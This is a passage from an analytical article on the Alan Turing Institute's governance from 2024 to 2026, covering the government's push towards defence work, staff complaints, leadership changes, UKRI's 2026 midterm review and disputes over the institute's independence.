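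Events outside the institute partly explain the timing. The prime minister had just committed the UK to NATO's target of spending 5% of national income on defence and security by 2035, and a government defence review had called for more AI and autonomous systems. When the BBC asked whether money for the institute would count towards the target, Downing Street did not rule it out.

A few weeks later the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, went much further. According to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank*, it wanted to replace the whole board, giving priority to leaders from AI, defence and start-ups, and to appoint a chief executive with defence experience. The 2024 panel had expressed confidence in the chair and the chief executive. The think tank fairly complained that the institute had spread itself too thin, and the institute had said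 much the same about its own past. The claim that it had ignored defence is harder to accept, because defence was one of its three grand challenges and its only source of outside income that was growing strongly.

Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, replied to Kyle on 15 August. They agreed to "step up" the defence work and to build closer ties with the defence and security agencies "at executive and board level", according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). The Stack reported that officials and institute staff had already formed a senior working group, which would meet regularly. Work on health and the environment, two challenges the 2024 panel had backed on their merits, would now continue only where it supported the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders.

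### Complaints, departures and a new programme

At the end of 2024, 93 of the institute's staff, roughly one in five, signed a letter expressing a lack of confidence in the leadership team. In April 2025 the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said only 22 of 104 projects would go forward. By August the institute had told about 50 people they were at risk of redundancy.

That month the press reported that staff had complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They alleged that the institute was in danger of collapse, that its leaders had misused public funds and that the trustees had failed to provide direction or ensure accountability. The last allegation is the most relevant to the 2024 reforms, which had given the trustees more freedom to direct the institute. UnHerd's writer attributed the complaint to staff aggrieved that their projects had been cut,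 which may explain its timing but has no bearing on whether the allegations were true.

UKRI had received an earlier anonymous complaint and passed it to the institute's own whistleblowing team because the institute was a separate legal entity. The institute said an independent investigation had found no concerns. In October, Gurr told the BBC that a third party had looked into every complaint and found "no substance" (Horton, 2025, *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities*). This is some reassurance, but Gurr chaired the board that staff had accused.

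The regulator, a more independent judge, had opened a regulatory compliance case by 5 September, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). It later gave the trustees regulatory advice, a milder step than an official warning or a statutory inquiry.

Innes's departure became public on 4 September. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) reported that Innes would stay until the restructuring finished later in the year. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in a reshuffle the same month, but the new direction continued after both changes. Electronic Specifier's *CEO of Alan Turing Institute steps down amid strategic shift* reported that the board had told its recruiters to find someone who would work more closely with defence and security partners and strengthen expertise in the field,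 "including at board level".

Peers were meanwhile asking what the £100 million grant had achieved. In a question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), one asked for the government's assessment of the institute against the terms of the grant, including its delivery plans, annual reviews and performance indicators. Lord Vallance, the science minister, answered on 18 September that the institute had "made progress with its recent reforms" but needed to take further steps towards "a more focused model". He gave none of the indicators requested. His answer amounts to a general verdict on condition 3C, the plan for choosing what to start and stop, and did not help outsiders check the institute's progress.

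Another peer asked about the possible closure of the public policy programme, whose two co-directors had left. According to Parallel Parliament, Vallance began his reply with the 2024 review and its advice on delivering *Turing 2.0*. The review was an odd authority to cite, since its panel had called the institute's guidance for policymakers a significant achievement.

In October the institute announced its new programme, which had missions in all three original fields and added one to protect critical infrastructure from cyber attacks. The board also commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former commander of the UK's Air and Space Warfare Centre, to advise on supporting the government's ambitions in defence and intelligence. This gave Kyle more defence work without dropping the other fields, and ministers seemed to accept it for the time being. On 30 October a peer asked how the government would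 stop the new cyber-defence work from taking money from other research. Baroness Lloyd replied on 12 November that defence was one of three grand challenges and that the new mission sat "within that framework", according to Parallel Parliament, but she did not promise to protect the other two.

Gurr left in the spring of 2026 for a five-year term as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority. The board chose George Williamson as the next chief executive, to start in May. By the time UKRI published its assessment, the chair and chief executive who had carried out the 2024 reforms had both left.

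### The 2026 midterm review

UKRI published the conclusions on 2 April 2026, just before the Easter weekend. The title of its announcement, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, differs by one word from the title it used in 2024, which helps explain why people confuse the two reviews.

The reviewers had to assess whether the institute was delivering "the focus, performance and strategic contribution expected of a national institute". UKRI describes their work as independent and refers to a panel, but its 2026 announcement does not name the members or interviewees, or mention a full report. The 2024 report named every panel member and all 61 interviewees. Readers of the 2026 announcement cannot see the evidence for the verdict or tell how independent the panel was of UKRI or ministers.

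In March 2025, before Kyle intervened, UKRI published a contract notice for outside reviews, *Provision of Reviews for the Alan Turing Institute gateway 3 Review* (2025). It is unclear whether that work contributed to the midterm review, which EPSRC had in any case required when it awarded the five-year grant.

The panel found "strong foundations" and "clear evidence of scientific excellence". However, it judged that "overall strategic alignment and value for money are not yet satisfactory". The headline of UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* turns this into a judgement on the whole institute, which is harsher than what UKRI published. The panel made five main recommendations:

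- a single mission "with national resilience, security and defence at its core";
- stronger and more transparent governance and setting of priorities;
- the return of external scientific advice and scrutiny;
- better engagement with the main stakeholders, including places for them on the board;
- a value-for-money framework agreed with EPSRC.

The last of these raises the question of how the panel judged value for money. To do so, a funder has to decide which results it wants and how much they are worth to it. If EPSRC and the institute had yet to agree a framework, the panel must have used some other standard, which the announcement does not describe. The panel may have meant only that nobody could show the money was well spent. That would be a serious criticism, but it would not mean that the institute had wasted the money, and EPSRC would share the blame for awarding £100 million without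 first deciding how to judge its value.

### What changed between the two reviews

The two panels agreed about the science and disagreed about what it was for.

| Subject | 2024 review | 2026 midterm review |
|---|---|---|
| Research | High quality | Clear evidence of excellence |
| Purpose | Three grand challenges, with a plan for delivering them | One mission centred on resilience, security and defence |
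| Governance | End the founding universities' control | Make governance and priorities stronger and more transparent |
| Scientific advice | Seek outside strategic advice (from the auditors) | Reinstate external advice and scrutiny |
| Board | Broader and independent | Include the main stakeholders |
| Money | Five-year forecast and a core grant that others can track | Value-for-money framework |
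| Next step | Four conditions on further core funding | A plan by September 2026, then an independent assessment |

The 2026 announcement does not mention the founding universities' vetoes. This suggests that the new constitution had dealt with the 2024 panel's main complaint, and that the remaining trouble was how the board and executives used their new freedom. The call for transparent priorities also suggests this, since the institute had by then cut its list of projects drastically without explaining the individual choices in public.

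The institute had gone backwards on scientific advice. Its board of independent scientific advisers had lapsed in 2021–22, before the first review. Its Research and Innovation Advisory Committee lapsed in February 2024, when the members replaced the joint venture agreement, a change the panel had asked for in condition 1C. The panel had finished its report by then, but UKRI had not yet published it. When the institute then chose which projects to end, it had no standing scientific committee to question the choices, although it did commission outside reviews of some of the work. This is the clearest case of the 2026 panel having to repeat advice from 2024.

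The recommendation on board seats also resembles 1C, but it may have a different effect. The 2024 panel wanted trustees who would protect the institute from its most powerful backers. In 2026 UKRI did not say which stakeholders it meant, but with a security mission they would presumably include the defence and intelligence agencies, which are also the institute's customers. A trustee from an agency that buys the institute's research would have much the same conflict of interest as a trustee from a university that receives its grants, but would not have a veto. The board could manage this, for example by keeping such trustees out of decisions on their own agencies' contracts, but it would need an independent majority, which the institute had come close to but not reached after sixteen months.

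The value-for-money framework extends condition 4C, which was meant to show where the money went. The framework should also show whether the results were worth having. The institute could not show this without first showing where the money went, and outsiders still could not follow the core grant through its accounts.

The 2026 panel's recommendation of a single mission is the exception, because the 2024 review had praised the institute's three grand challenges and recommended that it get on with them (EPSRC, 2024). Even if the institute had met every condition on time, with a full plan for health, the environment and defence, it would still have fallen short of what the panel recommended. "Strategic alignment" therefore covers two different problems. The institute had been slow to make its choices, which was its own fault. It was also out of line with ministers' security policy, but they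 adopted that policy after the 2024 review, so the institute could hardly have complied with it before then.

### The dispute over independence

The strongest objections came from people who thought defence work was legitimate but should not crowd out everything else. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat co-chair of Parliament's all-party group on AI, told Times Higher Education that making defence "virtually the exclusive domain" of the institute would pervert its original mission (*UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, 2025). He wanted it to give the government "dispassionate advice" on ethics and regulation. An institute that depends on one set of departments for its purpose and money would find it harder to tell them, for example, that a military use of AI was unsafe.

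Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, objected that the narrower focus could exclude many researchers, and that people might then stop seeing the institute as a national one. The 2024 panel had similarly expected a national institute to bring together the whole field. An unnamed employee argued that AI's value lies in its many applications and that a national institute should work on that scale.

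The government replied that the institute was "heavily reliant on public funding", so it was "fair that we have some kind of input on its future". This argument has considerable merit, because taxpayers supplied most of the institute's income, nobody had properly defined its role towards the government, and the 2024 panel had asked ministers to help define it. A security mission at least gives the institute a clear job. Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir's British business, also welcomed the change, arguing that the UK was in an AI arms race, though Palantir sells software to the armed forces and has an interest in such spending.

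The government is less convincing when it calls the institute "independent". According to Parallel Parliament, Vallance told peers who asked about the whistleblower's complaint that the institute was an independent organisation and responsible for dealing with it, and he gave a similar answer to a question about reports that universities were threatening to sue over cancelled partnerships. Yet ministers were proposing the institute's research priorities and the sort of people who should lead it. A funder can reasonably choose what research to pay for while leaving staff complaints to the employer. But asking for a different executive team goes further, and makes it harder for the government to disclaim responsibility for the consequences of the reorganisation.

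English charity law lets the trustees accept public money with conditions, but they must decide for themselves that the work serves the charity's purposes. The institute's charitable object is probably broad enough to allow a defence institute as readily as a general one. In practice the trustees had little room to refuse. After Innes resigned, leaders reportedly told a staff meeting that health and environment work might continue with money from outside government, and then that the institute needed to concentrate on the government's priorities. They allegedly added that digital society and policy did not interest ministers. If that account is accurate, the preferences of a single funder had replaced the founding universities' vetoes, and the new constitution did nothing to restrain that funder.

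### The plan and the assessment of autumn 2026

UKRI gave the institute until September 2026 to produce a plan and a set of "critical success factors", the things that have to go right for the plan to work. UKRI would help Williamson develop them, and someone independent would then assess them. This was gentler than the 2024 conditions, since the announcement included no threat to withhold the rest of the £100 million. The independent assessment was also an improvement on 2024, when EPSRC judged for itself whether the institute had done enough and published little about how it decided.

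The next public verdict came on 30 November, when Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found the institute making "positive progress" on value for money and on the right trajectory after a turbulent period. This was probably the independent assessment promised in April, because it came two months after the plan was due and dealt with one of the two failings that UKRI had identified. That is not certain, because Times Higher Education calls it a "midterm review", the name UKRI had already given to the exercise it finished in April, and UKRI does not appear to have published the assessment.

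Progress on value for money is welcome at an institute that had been running deficits and repaying overclaimed grants, but it does not show that governance has improved. The board could spend money more carefully without restoring its scientific advisers or deciding who should sit on it. "Positive progress" is also a weaker verdict than "satisfactory", the standard the institute had missed in April, and without the assessment itself there is no way to tell how far the institute had moved towards that standard in eight months.
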